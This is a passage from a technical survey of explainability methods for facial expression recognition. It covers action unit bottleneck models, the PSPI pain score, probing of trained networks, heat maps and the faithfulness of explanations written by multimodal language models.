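For faces, x is the image, c is the list of action unit scores, and y is the emotion label. The first function, g, is a unit detector, usually a large neural network. The second, f, is usually much simpler and takes only the unit scores as input, so two faces with identical scores must get the same label, however different they look.

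A developer can train the two functions in three ways:

1. Independently. The developer trains g to detect the units, and trains f on the human coders' units. In use, f receives g's scores, errors included.
2. Sequentially. The developer trains g first, then trains f on g's scores, so that f can adjust to the detector's habits. If g often misses AU7, f can learn to rely on it less.
3. Jointly. The developer trains both at once to minimise

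   total error = error on the label + λ × error on the units,

   where λ sets how much the units matter. With a small λ, the "AU6" score can drift toward whatever helps to predict the emotion.

Koh and colleagues tested all three on knee x-rays, where the model graded arthritis using concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of 200 bird species, where the concepts included wing colour. They compared the three with a standard network that had no concepts and with a "multitask" network that predicted the concepts and the label side by side.

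| Model | Typical error in arthritis grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Multitask network | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions for the x-rays, perhaps because radiologists use those same concepts to assign the grade, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by between 2 and 7 percentage points. Emotion recognition is probably more like the bird task, since annotators don't identify action units before they label a face "happy".

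The multitask network performed best on the bird data, but its label doesn't depend on its concept scores, so changing the AU6 score in such a model would not change the "happiness" label.

### From unit scores to a label

The simplest f is a lookup table, such as the one that López-Gil and colleagues applied to deepfakes.

A program can also learn decision rules from examples. Khademi, Kiapour and colleagues (2010), in *Analysis, Interpretation, and Recognition of Facial Action Units and Expressions*, estimated the intensity of each unit in the posed Cohn-Kanade videos. They proposed giving these intensities to J48, a rule learner that produces a tree of conditions such as "if AU12 is above 0.5 and AU4 is below 0.3, then happiness" (an invented example). Their detector found 88.8% of upper-face units and 95.4% of lower-face units. Rules learned from these posed expressions may not hold for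 spontaneous ones.

A single tree is easy to follow, but developers often combine many for better accuracy. *Interpretable Multimodal Classification with Linear Discriminant Tree Ensembles* (Moattari, 2026) uses such ensembles to classify emotion from speech, sound and facial features. Because 200 trees are too many to read, the method summarises which features mattered most. These summaries matched human annotations 62.2% of the time on one dataset, compared with 43.2% for the usual summary. This is evidence that the summaries are plausible, but it doesn't show that they are faithful to how the model classifies.

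A linear model gives each unit a weight and adds up the results, as *A Weighted Facial Expression Analysis for Pain Level Estimation* does for its expression scores. Suppose a developer has arrived at this (made-up) formula:

happiness score = 2 × AU6 + 3 × AU12 − 2.5 × AU4 − 2

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

For the photograph of the smiling woman, the detector gives 0.2 for AU6, 0.9 for AU12 and 0.1 for AU4. A FACS coder sees that her cheeks are clearly raised and changes AU6 to 0.9.

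| Term | Detector's scores | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × AU6 | 0.40 | 1.80 |
| 3 × AU12 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| −2.5 × AU4 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Constant | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Happiness score | 0.85 | 2.25 |
| Probability | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Koh and colleagues call such a correction an intervention. The table also shows how much each unit contributed. Before the correction, setting AU12 to 0 would have lowered the probability from 0.70 to 0.14, while setting AU6 to 0 would have lowered it only to 0.61. So "Happiness, mainly because of AU12" would be a more faithful explanation than "AU6 and AU12 present".

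An intervention changes the program's estimate of what the face is doing, not the face itself, and Koh and colleagues are careful about this distinction. The rise from 0.70 to 0.90 shows only how this formula uses AU6. It doesn't mean that the woman would feel happier if she raised her cheeks, or even that observers would be more likely to call her happy.

A classifier sometimes needs to model interactions between action units, as when AU1 changes what AU4 looks like. A graph network can do this by treating each unit as a node and passing information between nodes before predicting a label. *Explainable graph attention network for stress recognition (StressGAT) via differential action units* (2026) uses this approach to recognize stress from OpenFace 2.0 intensities. Its connections are harder to interpret than a list of weights, because AU4 may affect the result through several other units.

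However readable f is, it still depends on the detector g, whose scores are often wrong.

### Pain, where the formula is known

For most emotions, nobody knows which units a classifier ought to use. For the pain score in UNBC-McMaster, they do, because it comes from a formula. *Classification of elderly pain severity* traces it to a study by Kenneth Prkachin and Patricia Solomon, in which FACS coders scored the faces of 129 people with shoulder pain as they moved. The resulting Prkachin and Solomon Pain Intensity score (PSPI) is

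PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43,

where "max" means the larger of the two numbers. The researchers convert the FACS grades A to E into 1 to 5. *SynPAIN* (2025), a set of synthetic pain faces, gives a range of 0 to 16, which works only if AU43 (closed eyes) counts as 0 or 1.

Suppose a man lifts his sore arm and a coder scores AU4 at 2, AU6 at 3, AU7 at 4, AU9 at 0, AU10 at 2, and his eyes as closed. His PSPI is 2 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 9. The formula uses only the higher score from each pair because the paired movements have related muscular causes, according to *Facial representations of complex affective states combining pain and a negative emotion*. AU6 and AU7 both narrow the eye, and AU9 and AU10 involve different stages of the same muscle's contraction, so adding both scores in a pair would count much the same action twice.

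If a network learns to predict PSPI from pixels, its output for this man should depend on AU4, AU7, AU10 and AU43. An explanation that named AU6 would be wrong even though AU6 is present in his face, because changing it from 3 to 2 leaves the score at 9. Happiness has no comparable formula against which researchers could check an explanation.

But a man squinting hard at small print could score 3 on both AU4 and AU7, which gives him a PSPI of 6 without any pain. *Automated Pain Detection from Facial Expressions using FACS* (2018) notes that the same units also occur with disgust, sadness, fear and anger. Conversely, *Using AI to Detect Pain through Facial Expressions* points out that people with Parkinson's disease may be in pain without making these movements.

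Papers disagree on how closely the score correlates with patients' self-reported pain. *Pain Intensity Estimation by a Self--Taught Selection of Histograms of Topographical Features* (2015) cites correlations of 0.66 or higher, whereas *Personalized Automatic Estimation of Self-reported Pain Intensity from Facial Expressions* (2017) reports that facial expressions and self-reports usually correlate poorly, because some people are much more expressive than others. Even a correlation of 0.66 would leave more than half of the variation in self-reported pain unexplained.

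The 2017 paper tries to correct for this by using the ratio between the pain observers see in a person and the pain that person reports as a measure of expressiveness. This is sensible for patients who can rate their own pain, but *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment* describes self-report as the primary method for them anyway. Facial scoring matters most for people who can't report their pain, such as some people with dementia, and they can't supply the ratings the correction needs.

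PSPI's action units also suit some patients better than others. Infants in pain tend to cry and use more of the lower face, so *AuE-IPA* (2022) argues that PSPI describes them poorly. *Classification of elderly pain severity* cites a later review that adds AU25, AU26 and AU27, which open the mouth. PSPI does not include these units, so a model could reproduce its scores perfectly without detecting an open mouth.

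### What happens when only the units are left

*Leveraging Previous Facial Action Units Knowledge for Emotion Recognition on Faces* (Masur, Costa and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of classifying emotion in CAER-S, a collection of frames from 79 television shows. In some versions, the emotion classifier received only a short list of scores from an action unit detector. In another, it received the detector's heat maps, which contain 5,760 numbers and show where on the face the detector responded.

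| What the emotion classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unit scores, detector trained on BP4D | 62% |
| Unit scores, detector trained on DISFA | 66% |
| Features from an ordinary face network | 70% |
| Unit heat maps, detector trained on BP4D | 77% |
| Ordinary face features plus the surrounding scene | 87% |
| Face, scene and body | 89% |

Training on action units seems to have helped, since the heat maps outperformed the ordinary features by 7 points. Reducing each face to a few scores lowered performance by 4 to 8 points compared with the same features. The designs differed in other ways too, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much the reduction hurts performance.

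They may also understate it. Masur and colleagues continued training the detectors on emotion labels with nothing to keep the unit scores accurate, which corresponds to joint training with λ set to 0. When they tested the DISFA detector on action units again, its F1 had dropped from 82% to 56% for AU12 and from 64% to 1% for AU6. The score in the "AU6" position no longer indicated whether the cheeks were raised. If they had kept the unit scores fixed, the emotion accuracy would probably have been lower than 66%.

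Masur and colleagues are more optimistic, and see the model's remaining ability to recognise units as a step toward explainable systems. That is fair for AU12, but recognition of AU6 collapsed. The collapse is easy to miss from accuracy alone, which fell only from 94% to 91%.

The DISFA detector also had a very small vocabulary of eight units, and happiness was the only emotion in CAER-S whose predicted configuration it could fully represent. Even with perfect detection, it could not have explained an angry face in terms of the full set of units predicted for anger.

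### Steering a network toward the right regions

Another approach leaves the classifier unrestricted but encourages it to look where the units are. Belharbi, Pedersoli and colleagues (2024), in *Guided Interpretable Facial Expression Recognition via Spatial Action Unit Cues*, do this during training, without any unit labels:

1. A program locates 68 landmarks on the face.
2. It looks up the photograph's emotion label in a table of configurations and marks the matching regions. For a face labelled "happiness", it marks the cheeks, the lip corners and the lips. This is the AU map.
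3. It averages the network's internal responses at each position, which gives an attention map.
4. It compares the two maps, using the cosine measure that Snoek and colleagues used for lists of units, and penalises the network when they differ:

   total error = classification error + λ × (1 − similarity)

Once the network is in use, there is no emotion label to look up, so the reader sees only the attention the network has learned.

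The method improved accuracy at least slightly for all eleven networks that Belharbi and colleagues tried, on both AffectNet and RAF-DB, another collection of labelled face photographs. The change was clearest in APViT, a network that selects which parts of the image to use.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Similarity to the AU map |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB | Ordinary | 91.00% | 0.38 |
| RAF-DB | With AU maps | 91.03% | 0.85 |
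| AffectNet | Ordinary | 60.62% | 0.45 |
| AffectNet | With AU maps | 62.28% | 0.84 |

Too much steering reduces accuracy somewhat. In a test with a simpler network, accuracy rose until λ reached about 4 and then fell, while the similarity of the maps kept improving until λ reached about 8. A short follow-up, *Spatial Action Unit Cues for Interpretable Deep Facial Expression Recognition* (2024), continues this work.

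The maps have a serious weakness as explanations because they come from the emotion label rather than the face. Every face labelled "happiness" gets a map that marks the cheeks, whether or not the person raised them. A similarity of 0.85 therefore means that the network focuses on the regions conventionally associated with the labelled emotion. Belharbi and colleagues acknowledge that some marked units may be inactive, and suggest using coded units or a unit detector instead.

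It is also unclear how much the attention maps reveal about the decision. On RAF-DB, the attention shifted considerably while accuracy stayed almost the same. Belharbi and colleagues conclude that the network found different features that worked just as well. This is possible, but the label might also depend on details that the average in step 3 hides. Covering the cheeks and checking whether the network still predicted "happiness" would help to distinguish these explanations, but their further experiments varied only λ and the layer where they applied the penalty.

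### Removing the bypass

Many systems that use action units also give the classifier other information. *STAG* (2026), which recognises very brief expressions, combines an encoding of the action units with video features, and omits the encoding when the units are unlabelled. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026) describes MMPL-FER, which adds text from a language model describing expressions in terms of action units. The emotion label need not depend on the action units in either system.

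Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, tested how such a bypass can affect an explanation. They studied pain in sheep, which trained observers score from named changes in the eyes, ears and nose. Their first model compared each part of the face with short clinical descriptions, such as "ears rotated backward", and added the result to ordinary image features. The model looked convincing because it produced tidy maps of which description it had used for each region, along with fluent sentences.

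The researchers then removed one description at a time. This changed the model's score by about 0.0001, when typical scores were between 1 and 10, so the descriptions had almost no influence on the answer. The model gave nearly equal weight to all four descriptions for each region, so it added almost the same thing to every image, and the answer depended almost entirely on the image features.

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán replaced this model with a bottleneck classifier that received only eight scores, for states such as a rotated ear or a partly closed eye. They trained those scores on labels for each region. Agreement with the pain labels, measured by kappa, was 0.524, compared with 0.578 for the first model and 0.609 for a plain image network. The results varied enough between test runs that the exact drop in agreement is uncertain, and only 24 of the 484 images showed severe pain.

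The eight scores captured much of what they were meant to. The model found 59% of the partly closed eyes, which made up 14% of the labelled eyes. Its overall accuracy on the states was 80%, below the 87% it would have scored by always naming the most common state. As with rare action units, overall accuracy is misleading here, because a model that finds no partly closed eyes can score higher than one that finds more than half of them.

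Training the same bottleneck without the labels for individual regions left kappa unchanged but reduced accuracy on the states from 80% to 11%. The label still depended entirely on eight scores with clinical names, but the names were now mostly wrong. Closing the bypass guarantees that the scores affect the label, but only training and testing on the concepts can show that a score called "ear rotated" measures ear rotation.

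They also found that letting regions exchange information raised kappa by 0.078 but lowered accuracy on the states by 0.110. With this exchange, the ear score partly reflected the eyes, as OpenFace 3.0's AU6 score may partly reflect the mouth.

### Scores that carry more than their names

A score that correctly detects its concept can also carry other information, which researchers call leakage. For example, a jointly trained model might give AU6 a score of 0.81 when the cheeks are raised and the teeth show, and 0.74 when the cheeks are equally raised but the lips are closed. Both scores count as "present", so the model looks accurate on AU6. But f receives the exact numbers and can learn that 0.81 means the teeth are showing.

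*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to the training rule, which rewards a score for containing information about its concept but doesn't penalize any additional information. In principle, a single score could encode the entire image.

Leakage also spoils corrections. When a coder marks AU6 as present, the program has to enter a number for it, often one near the top of the scores seen in training. If the highest AU6 scores came from toothy grins, the correction also adds information about teeth that the coder didn't intend. Almudévar and colleagues propose an extra training penalty whenever a score can't be predicted from its concept label. All faces with raised cheeks should then get nearly the same AU6 score, leaving little room for other information.

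A simpler remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to f. That would remove the difference between 0.81 and 0.74, but it wouldn't help if the detector marked a unit as present based on the wrong evidence.

Most research on whether concept bottleneck models work as intended uses photographs of birds. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu (2021) examined which parts of the image influenced the concept scores and found that they did not meaningfully match the concepts. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) gave classifiers only the human concept annotations for each photograph. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, which came from 200 species, whereas published accuracies for common bottleneck models exceed 70%. Some of the difference may be legitimate, because the annotations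 are noisy and a picture can show finer degrees of a concept than "present" or "absent". But the gap is large enough to suggest that the models use a good deal of information that the concepts don't express.

One cause is that developers usually give every photograph of a species the same concept labels. These labels match what annotators recorded for the individual photographs only 82% of the time. A model can score 100% on the shared labels by recognising the species and outputting the labels assigned to it, even when a branch hides the bird's legs.

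A network can learn the same shortcut from facial datasets. When Masur and colleagues tested their model on CAER-S, they assumed that every happy face contained AU6 and AU12, and Belharbi and colleagues made a similar assumption for every emotion in their maps. If a developer uses a table of emotions and their action units to fill in missing unit labels, a network can learn to recognise "happy" and report the units listed for it, AU6 and AU12, even if the scores are rounded.

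Saralajew and colleagues found that the biggest source of extra information was how much of the image each score could use. When they limited each score to a small patch, the species accuracy recoverable from the scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to what the annotations support. Even with small patches, the model often used the bird's head to decide about its wings and tail. The bird percentages can't be assumed to hold for faces, which have far fewer categories, but the tests would be easy to adapt. For example, a researcher could cover the cheeks and see whether the AU6 score falls.

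They also tested concept embedding models, which show the reader one score per concept but pass a longer list of numbers to the classifier. The displayed scores weren't enough to reproduce these models' answers, and they barely changed when the relevant part of the bird was covered. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that such models also gain less when someone corrects their concepts. Models that seemed to bypass their concepts less improved more after correct changes and got worse after incorrect ones, as expected of a model that uses its concepts.

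Corrections take effort even when they work. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes an earlier method for choosing which concepts to correct first. That method halved the error after an average of 12 corrections, compared with 43 when the concepts were picked at random. Users are unlikely to make 12 corrections to one photograph of a face, so a useful program would have to identify the one or two action units that matter most to correct. Some models save effort by updating related concepts automatically, but this could introduce errors with faces, since correcting AU12 might also raise the score for AU6.

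### When the list lacks a concept

Adding the surrounding scene to the face raised accuracy on the television frames from 70% to 87%, which shows how much a list of units can leave out. Even a very good AU detector cannot capture context outside the face, such as the fact that someone is standing at a graveside.

*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) describes two remedies for an incomplete list of concepts. A developer can let extra information bypass the bottleneck, which improves accuracy but makes the explanation less complete, or can add the missing concept to the list if someone has identified it.

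To find such gaps, they look for contradictions between concepts that people have named and features that an algorithm finds in a network without labels. Suppose a developer expects AU4 to count against happiness and AU6 to count in its favour, so that the two usually pull in opposite directions. In photographs taken in bright sun, however, people lower their brows and narrow their eyes at the same time, so both scores rise together. The developer's list has no entry for glare, and without one the two units seem to contradict each other. (The facial example is invented; Parisini and colleagues use a traveller who believes the Earth is flat.)

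In 50 simulations of each situation, the measure was higher when a hidden concept created such a contradiction than when it didn't. The measure doesn't show what the hidden concept is, so someone still has to look at the photographs and recognise the sun.

Saralajew and colleagues cite the view that, when the list is incomplete, some leakage may be necessary for an accurate model that people can still correct, as long as the leakage stays in a known place. For faces, the model might give a separate score for "other information in the image". The reader could then see, for example, that 40% of the case for "anger" came from something the program couldn't identify. This would at least describe the decision more accurately than a longer list of action units.

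Adding named concepts lets readers check more of the explanation. Gaze direction is a good candidate because software can estimate it and readers can compare the estimate with the photograph. Moattari's classifiers also use what people say and how they sound, so a reader could check the words against a recording. Other useful concepts are harder to add because the camera may not have recorded them. For example, knowing that someone has just missed a flight might explain a scowl better than any movement of the brows, but a photograph of the face doesn't show the missed flight.

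## Searching for action units inside trained networks

The classifiers described so far contain action units because developers built them in. But an ordinary network, trained only on faces and emotion labels, might develop action unit detectors by itself, since raised lip corners are a good way to tell happy faces from angry ones. If so, the explanation "happiness, because of AU12" could describe how an ordinary classifier works, without an added layer of action units.

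Khorrami, Paine and Huang (2015) ran the first well-known test, described in *Do Deep Neural Networks Learn Facial Action Units When Doing Expression Recognition?* They used a small convolutional network with three layers of 64, 128 and 256 filters. Such a network slides its filters over an image, and each filter gives a high number, its activation, wherever the image matches the pattern the filter has learned. They trained the network on 1,308 images from CK+, taking the first frame of each of the 327 labelled sequences as "neutral" and the last three as the emotion. The network labelled 95.1% of them correctly when tested on people it had not been trained on.

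To see what the third-layer filters responded to, they found the ten training images that activated a filter most and traced the activation back to the pixels responsible. They published the results for ten of the 256 filters. Some of the pictures look a lot like action units. One filter picks out the lip corners of smiling faces, another a wrinkled nose, and another the round open mouth of surprise.

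### Matching a filter to a unit

CK+ also has FACS codes, which the network never received. For each of the ten filters, Khorrami and colleagues split the images into those with a given unit and those without it, and compared how strongly the filter responded in the two groups. They measured the difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

divergence = sum over all response levels of (share with the unit × ln(share with the unit ÷ share without it))

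Here is an invented filter with three response levels:

| Filter's response | With AU12 | Without AU12 | With AU4 | Without AU4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Medium | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Strong | 70% | 10% | 30% | 20% |

For AU12 the divergence is 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.7) + 0.2 × ln(1) + 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.1), or 1.17. For AU4 it is 0.03, close to the 0 that two identical columns would give. So this filter is matched to AU12.

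Three of the ten real filters matched AU12, and the others matched AU1, AU5, AU9, AU17, AU24, AU25 and AU27. In most cases, the action unit corresponded to the part of the face shown in the pictures. Khorrami and colleagues concluded that some filters learn to detect specific units from emotion labels alone, although they called this check preliminary.

Matching each filter to the action unit with the highest divergence is weaker evidence than it looks, because every filter gets a match, even a poor one. Divergence also does not capture direction, so a filter whose activation fell whenever AU12 appeared could score the same 1.17.

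A bigger problem is that the check can't separate an action unit from the emotion it goes with. CK+ kept the label "happy" only for faces with AU12, so a filter that responds to happy faces in general, or to teeth, will also respond differently to faces with and without AU12. Khorrami and colleagues point out that people often show their teeth when they smile, and that teeth are very distinctive, so their three AU12 filters might be detecting teeth. A better test would have used the 42 CK+ sequences that have AU12 but aren't labelled "happy". A real lip corner detector should respond to those too, including any with closed lips.

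The ten filters were also selected from a larger set, and the faces were posed. Three of the four images from each sequence are neighbouring frames, so a filter's top ten images may show the same person making the same expression three times.

Finally, the evidence is all correlational. Wan and colleagues distinguish methods that find associations in a network from methods that intervene on it. A simple intervention here could be to switch off the three AU12 filters and check whether the network still recognises happy faces.

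### More filters, same dataset

Breuer and Kimmel (2017), in *Deep Learning Perspective on the Origin of Facial Expressions*, trained a very similar network and checked more of it. Most of the 256 filters in its last convolutional layer were "dead", producing no useful output for any image. For each of 50 active filters, they took the few CK+ images that activated it most and matched the filter to an action unit only if all of those images contained that unit. Only 7 of the 50 failed this test. They see this as a computational justification for FACS.

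I doubt it justifies so much. If a filter's top images are all labelled "happy", they will all contain AU12, whatever the filter detects. The same is largely true of "angry" and "contempt", which CK+ also tied to particular units. Filters that detected whole emotions could therefore pass this test about as easily as filters that detected units.

They also trained networks on FER2013, which has nearly 36,000 photographs from the web, and on NovaEmotions, which has over 42,000 images of people playing a game. A network trained on FER2013 labelled 92.0% of CK+ faces correctly. One trained on CK+ labelled 69.3% of FER2013 faces correctly, close to the 72.1% for a network trained on FER2013 itself. This is good evidence that the features aren't specific to one dataset, but it doesn't show that they are action units, because the matching relied on the CK+ codes.

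Zhu, Fan and Yuan (2019), in *Explanation of CNN Mechanism Using Traditional Facial Affective Recognition*, roughly repeated the 2015 experiment, using the same dataset and layer sizes. They also found filters that resembled action units, but saw more mouth shapes among them than the three AU-based shapes they used for comparison. They suggest that the network divides the face more finely than FACS does. The comparison somewhat understates the detail in FACS, which has far more than three units for the mouth. Still, if they are right, a label such as "AU25" might only roughly describe what several filters detect.

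### Linear probes

A network could spread its information about raised cheeks over hundreds of filters, so there may be no single filter that matches AU6, the action unit for that movement. A linear probe can find information that is spread out in this way. The researcher freezes the network, records all the numbers in one layer for each face, and trains a weighted sum of them to predict whether AU6 is present. If the probe predicts AU6 accurately on new faces, the layer contains that information in an easily readable form.

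Breuer and Kimmel reused their emotion network's features to detect action units. They report 97.54% accuracy in classifying units as present or absent, but accuracy overstates a detector's performance because most units are absent from most faces.

Finding information in a network's output does not show that the network uses it. Colón, Castillo and O'Toole (2021), in *Facial expression is retained in deep networks trained for face identification*, took a network trained on 5.7 million images to tell people apart and gave it photographs of 58 actors posing seven expressions. Linear classifiers trained on its output identified happiness 76.8% of the time and fear 42.0%, when guessing would get about 14%. The output retained this information even though recognising a person mostly means ignoring their expression.

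Schwartz, O'Nell and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Classical View*, attached the same kind of readout to successive layers of a network trained on identity. Expression became easier to read in later layers, so the expression information isn't just a leftover from early processing. A network trained on expressions also carried information about identity.

These experiments tested emotion labels, but their lesson also applies to action units. Finding AU6 in an emotion classifier with a probe shows only that AU6 can be extracted from the classifier.

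Even the existence of selective units may mean little. In *Emerged human-like facial expression representation in a deep convolutional neural network*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022) searched one layer of an identity network for units (here, individual artificial neurons) that responded to expression but not to identity. They found 1,259 out of 100,352, or 1.25%, but at their significance threshold roughly 1% would appear to respond to expression by chance. As a group, these neurons did carry information about expression, since a classifier using them correctly labelled 68% of posed faces from a new collection, choosing from six emotions. On everyday AffectNet photographs, it was correct on 30%, compared with 47% for people.

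Zhou and colleagues then found similar neurons in a network trained only on objects and in an untrained network with random weights. Those neurons were much worse at classifying expressions, and their errors were not reliably human-like. But someone who only looked for expression-selective neurons would have found them in all three networks. The filter-matching studies needed an untrained network for comparison. Without one, it is hard to know how many of those 43 matches came from learning.

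A second useful comparison is how much a probe gains from a network's internal features over its emotion scores. Savchenko and Tsypliakova's unit detector did somewhat better with the internal features of emotion networks than with little more than their final expression scores, so the features held some information about units beyond the emotion, but not much.

### Concept vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) goes a step further than a probe, by asking whether a concept affects the output. For raised cheeks it would work like this:

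1. Collect photographs with AU6 and a set of random photographs, and run both through the network.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The direction at right angles to the dividing boundary is the concept activation vector for AU6.
3. For each photograph of a happy face, calculate whether a tiny step in that direction would raise the network's "happiness" score.
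4. Report the share of photographs for which it would. If the score would rise for 170 out of 200 happy faces, the result is 0.85.
5. Repeat with vectors made from random photographs, to see whether 0.85 is unusual.

Concept vectors come closer to what an explanation needs, but it is hard to know what a given vector represents. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that concept vectors can be inconsistent across layers, entangled with related concepts, and dependent on where in the image the concept appears. Entanglement is the obvious risk with faces. Most photographs with raised cheeks (AU6) also show a smile (AU12), so a vector labelled "AU6" may represent smiling instead. A careful researcher would include many faces that show AU6 without AU12, such as faces squinting in pain or bright sun.

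*Interpretability for Multimodal Emotion Recognition using Concept Activation Vectors* (2022) applied the method to emotion recognition software, but its concept for the face was an extreme expression, contrasted with a neutral one. A high score for this concept shows, as expected, that the network is sensitive to strong expressions, but it does not show which facial movements matter.

A high score for AU12 wouldn't rule out other influences on a model's prediction. The University of Jena's *Probing Bias in Facial Expression AI* reports that a person's sex, age and facial symmetry significantly skew the predictions of expression models, and that the models activate "happy" more strongly for women. An explanation that listed only action units would omit these influences, even if every unit listed was correct and had some effect on the prediction.

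### Heat maps and unit regions

Researchers have most often used heat maps to compare networks with action units. Gaya-Morey, Ramis-Guarinos and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Human-like Similarities of Automatic Facial Expression Recognition*, did this for twelve networks trained on posed expressions. They made one overall map for each network and emotion, 72 in total, and compared the maps with masks of the regions in Ekman and Friesen's descriptions.

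Their main measure was intersection over union, which is the area that the map and the mask share divided by the area that either covers. A perfect match gives 1. The average was 0.25, and the best network reached only 0.31. The mouth mattered for every network and emotion, while the eyes and nose mattered only for some.

Gaya-Morey and colleagues conclude that the networks align with human practice only to a limited extent. That seems right, and the figure may even overstate the alignment. If a map and a mask each covered 40% of the face and were unrelated, they would score 0.25 on average.

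Accuracy doesn't seem to require much overlap with the action unit regions either. Belharbi and colleagues trained eleven ordinary networks on RAF-DB, and the most accurate, APViT, had the attention map that least resembled those regions.

Rieger, Kollmann and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying Deep Learning-based Decisions for Facial Expression Recognition*, found low overlap between positive evidence and action unit regions even in a network trained to detect action units, so low overlap in an emotion network does not establish that it ignores them. They drew a box around the region of each unit and, for correct detections only, calculated how much of the positive evidence lay inside it. The share was seldom much more than half. For AU9 in CK+ it was 74%, but for the jaw drop (AU26) it was 33%, and for AU10 in a dataset of actors it was 20%. In some correct detections of a lowered brow, the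 evidence map highlighted the white background near the bottom of the picture.

Rieger and colleagues suspect biased data or an overfitted network. The boxes may also have been too tight, or the heat map method may have misplaced some of the evidence. If a unit detector can score this badly, a low score for an emotion network can't show that it has no unit detectors inside.

A high score wouldn't be conclusive either, because a heat map shows where the evidence was but doesn't identify the movement. A map centred on the lip corners fits AU12 and AU15 equally well, and would also fit a network that responded to lipstick.

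### Sparse autoencoders

All the filter-matching studies assumed that each filter represents one thing, which interpretability researchers now think is often false. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated patterns, and that a network may store more features than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons. For example, a filter might respond to both wrinkled noses and glasses frames. If its top ten images all showed wrinkled noses, researchers would miss its response to glasses.

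A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network meant to separate such mixtures. It turns a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero for any one image, and then reconstructs the original activations from that list. Ideally, each number stands for one recognisable feature. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats these features as hypotheses and calls for explanations that people can understand, test in controlled experiments and use to change the model's behaviour precisely.

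In a facial expression network, a researcher could look for a feature that responds to AU12 in happy, polite and embarrassed smiles, set it to zero, and see whether "happiness" predictions fall. Repeating this with a feature for visible teeth would show which feature the network relied on more. As of late 2026, no published study seems to have done this for facial expressions, although faces coded for action units and the necessary tools already exist.

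Even less is known about models that combine images with language. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* found no study in its collection that reported action unit detection results for such a model. Action units entered these models only as text, for example when developers turned FACS codes into written descriptions and trained the model to match them to faces. An "AU12" feature found in one of these models would be hard to call spontaneous, because the model had been given the description in advance.

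## Written explanations that name action units, and tests of their faithfulness

A multimodal language model takes an image and a question and generates its answer one word or part of a word at a time. Given a photograph of a scowling man, it might output "AU4 and AU7 are active, so he looks angry". As with the clinical descriptions in the first sheep classifier, the units may have almost no influence on the label, even though the "so" suggests that the label follows from them. The model can still use the whole photograph when it generates "angry".

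Developers teach models to write such sentences by giving them examples to imitate, by rewarding them for naming the right units, or both.

### Imitating written explanations

Li, Dao and colleagues (2024), in *Facial Affective Behavior Analysis with Instruction Tuning*, had GPT-4V describe emotions and, in separate questions, action units in photographs from AffectNet. The action unit descriptions are about four times as long as the emotion descriptions and often add what a movement might mean, for example that lowered brows indicate a scowl. Li and colleagues then trained a model, EmoLA, to reproduce the descriptions. They corrected by hand only the few hundred used for testing.

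This kind of training compares the model's output with GPT-4V's text piece by piece. A wrong unit number is only one error in a long paragraph, so a model can do fairly well by copying GPT-4V's phrasing. It also learns GPT-4V's mistakes. *FEALLM* (2025) reports a manual check of such labels in which 91% of the emotions were correct, but the average F1 was 0.76 for the action units and only 0.58 for the upper lip raiser (AU10).

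For FEALLM, another such model, GPT-4o was given each image with its existing emotion and unit labels from Aff-Wild2 and asked to explain how the emotion could be derived from the units. GPT-4o therefore had the emotion label before it wrote the explanation. If annotators had labelled a face with AU6 and AU12 as "fear", it would have had to explain how those units indicated fear.

Adding these explanations to the training data raised emotion accuracy from 63.7% to 67.4% and the F1 score for action units from 0.588 to 0.596. But the benchmark uses separate prompts for emotions and action units, so a correct list of units is not evidence that the model based its emotion label on them.

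Generated descriptions also mix what a face does with what it might mean. Kataria, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and Why*, had Gemini describe videos of faces, then had two AI models look for statements that went beyond what was visible. One flagged about 30% of the descriptions and the other about 40%. Gemini described the face in one clip as looking aggressive, and the suggested replacement described drawn-together brows and a tense jaw. Kataria and colleagues kept the interpretive descriptions in the training data because they thought them useful for predicting emotion. A model trained on these texts learns to move from describing facial movements (sign judgment) to inferring what they mean (message judgment) without indicating where it does so.

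### Rewarding correct units

In reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers to the same question, a formula scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. *Facial-R1* needed only 300 written examples from GPT-4o-mini to get started. After that, each answer earned

reward = F1 of the named units + 1 if the emotion is correct + 1 if the format is correct.

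Suppose a face has AU4, AU7 and AU23, and the correct label is "anger". An answer that names AU4 and AU7 and concludes "anger" scores 0.8 + 1 + 1 = 2.8. One that names all three units but concludes "sadness" scores 2. Correctly named units therefore add to the reward even when the label is wrong. In a shortened training run, removing the unit reward lowered F1 on DISFA from 0.60 to 0.43 and emotion accuracy on RAF-DB from 85.7% to 76.9%, so learning to name units seems to help with the label too.

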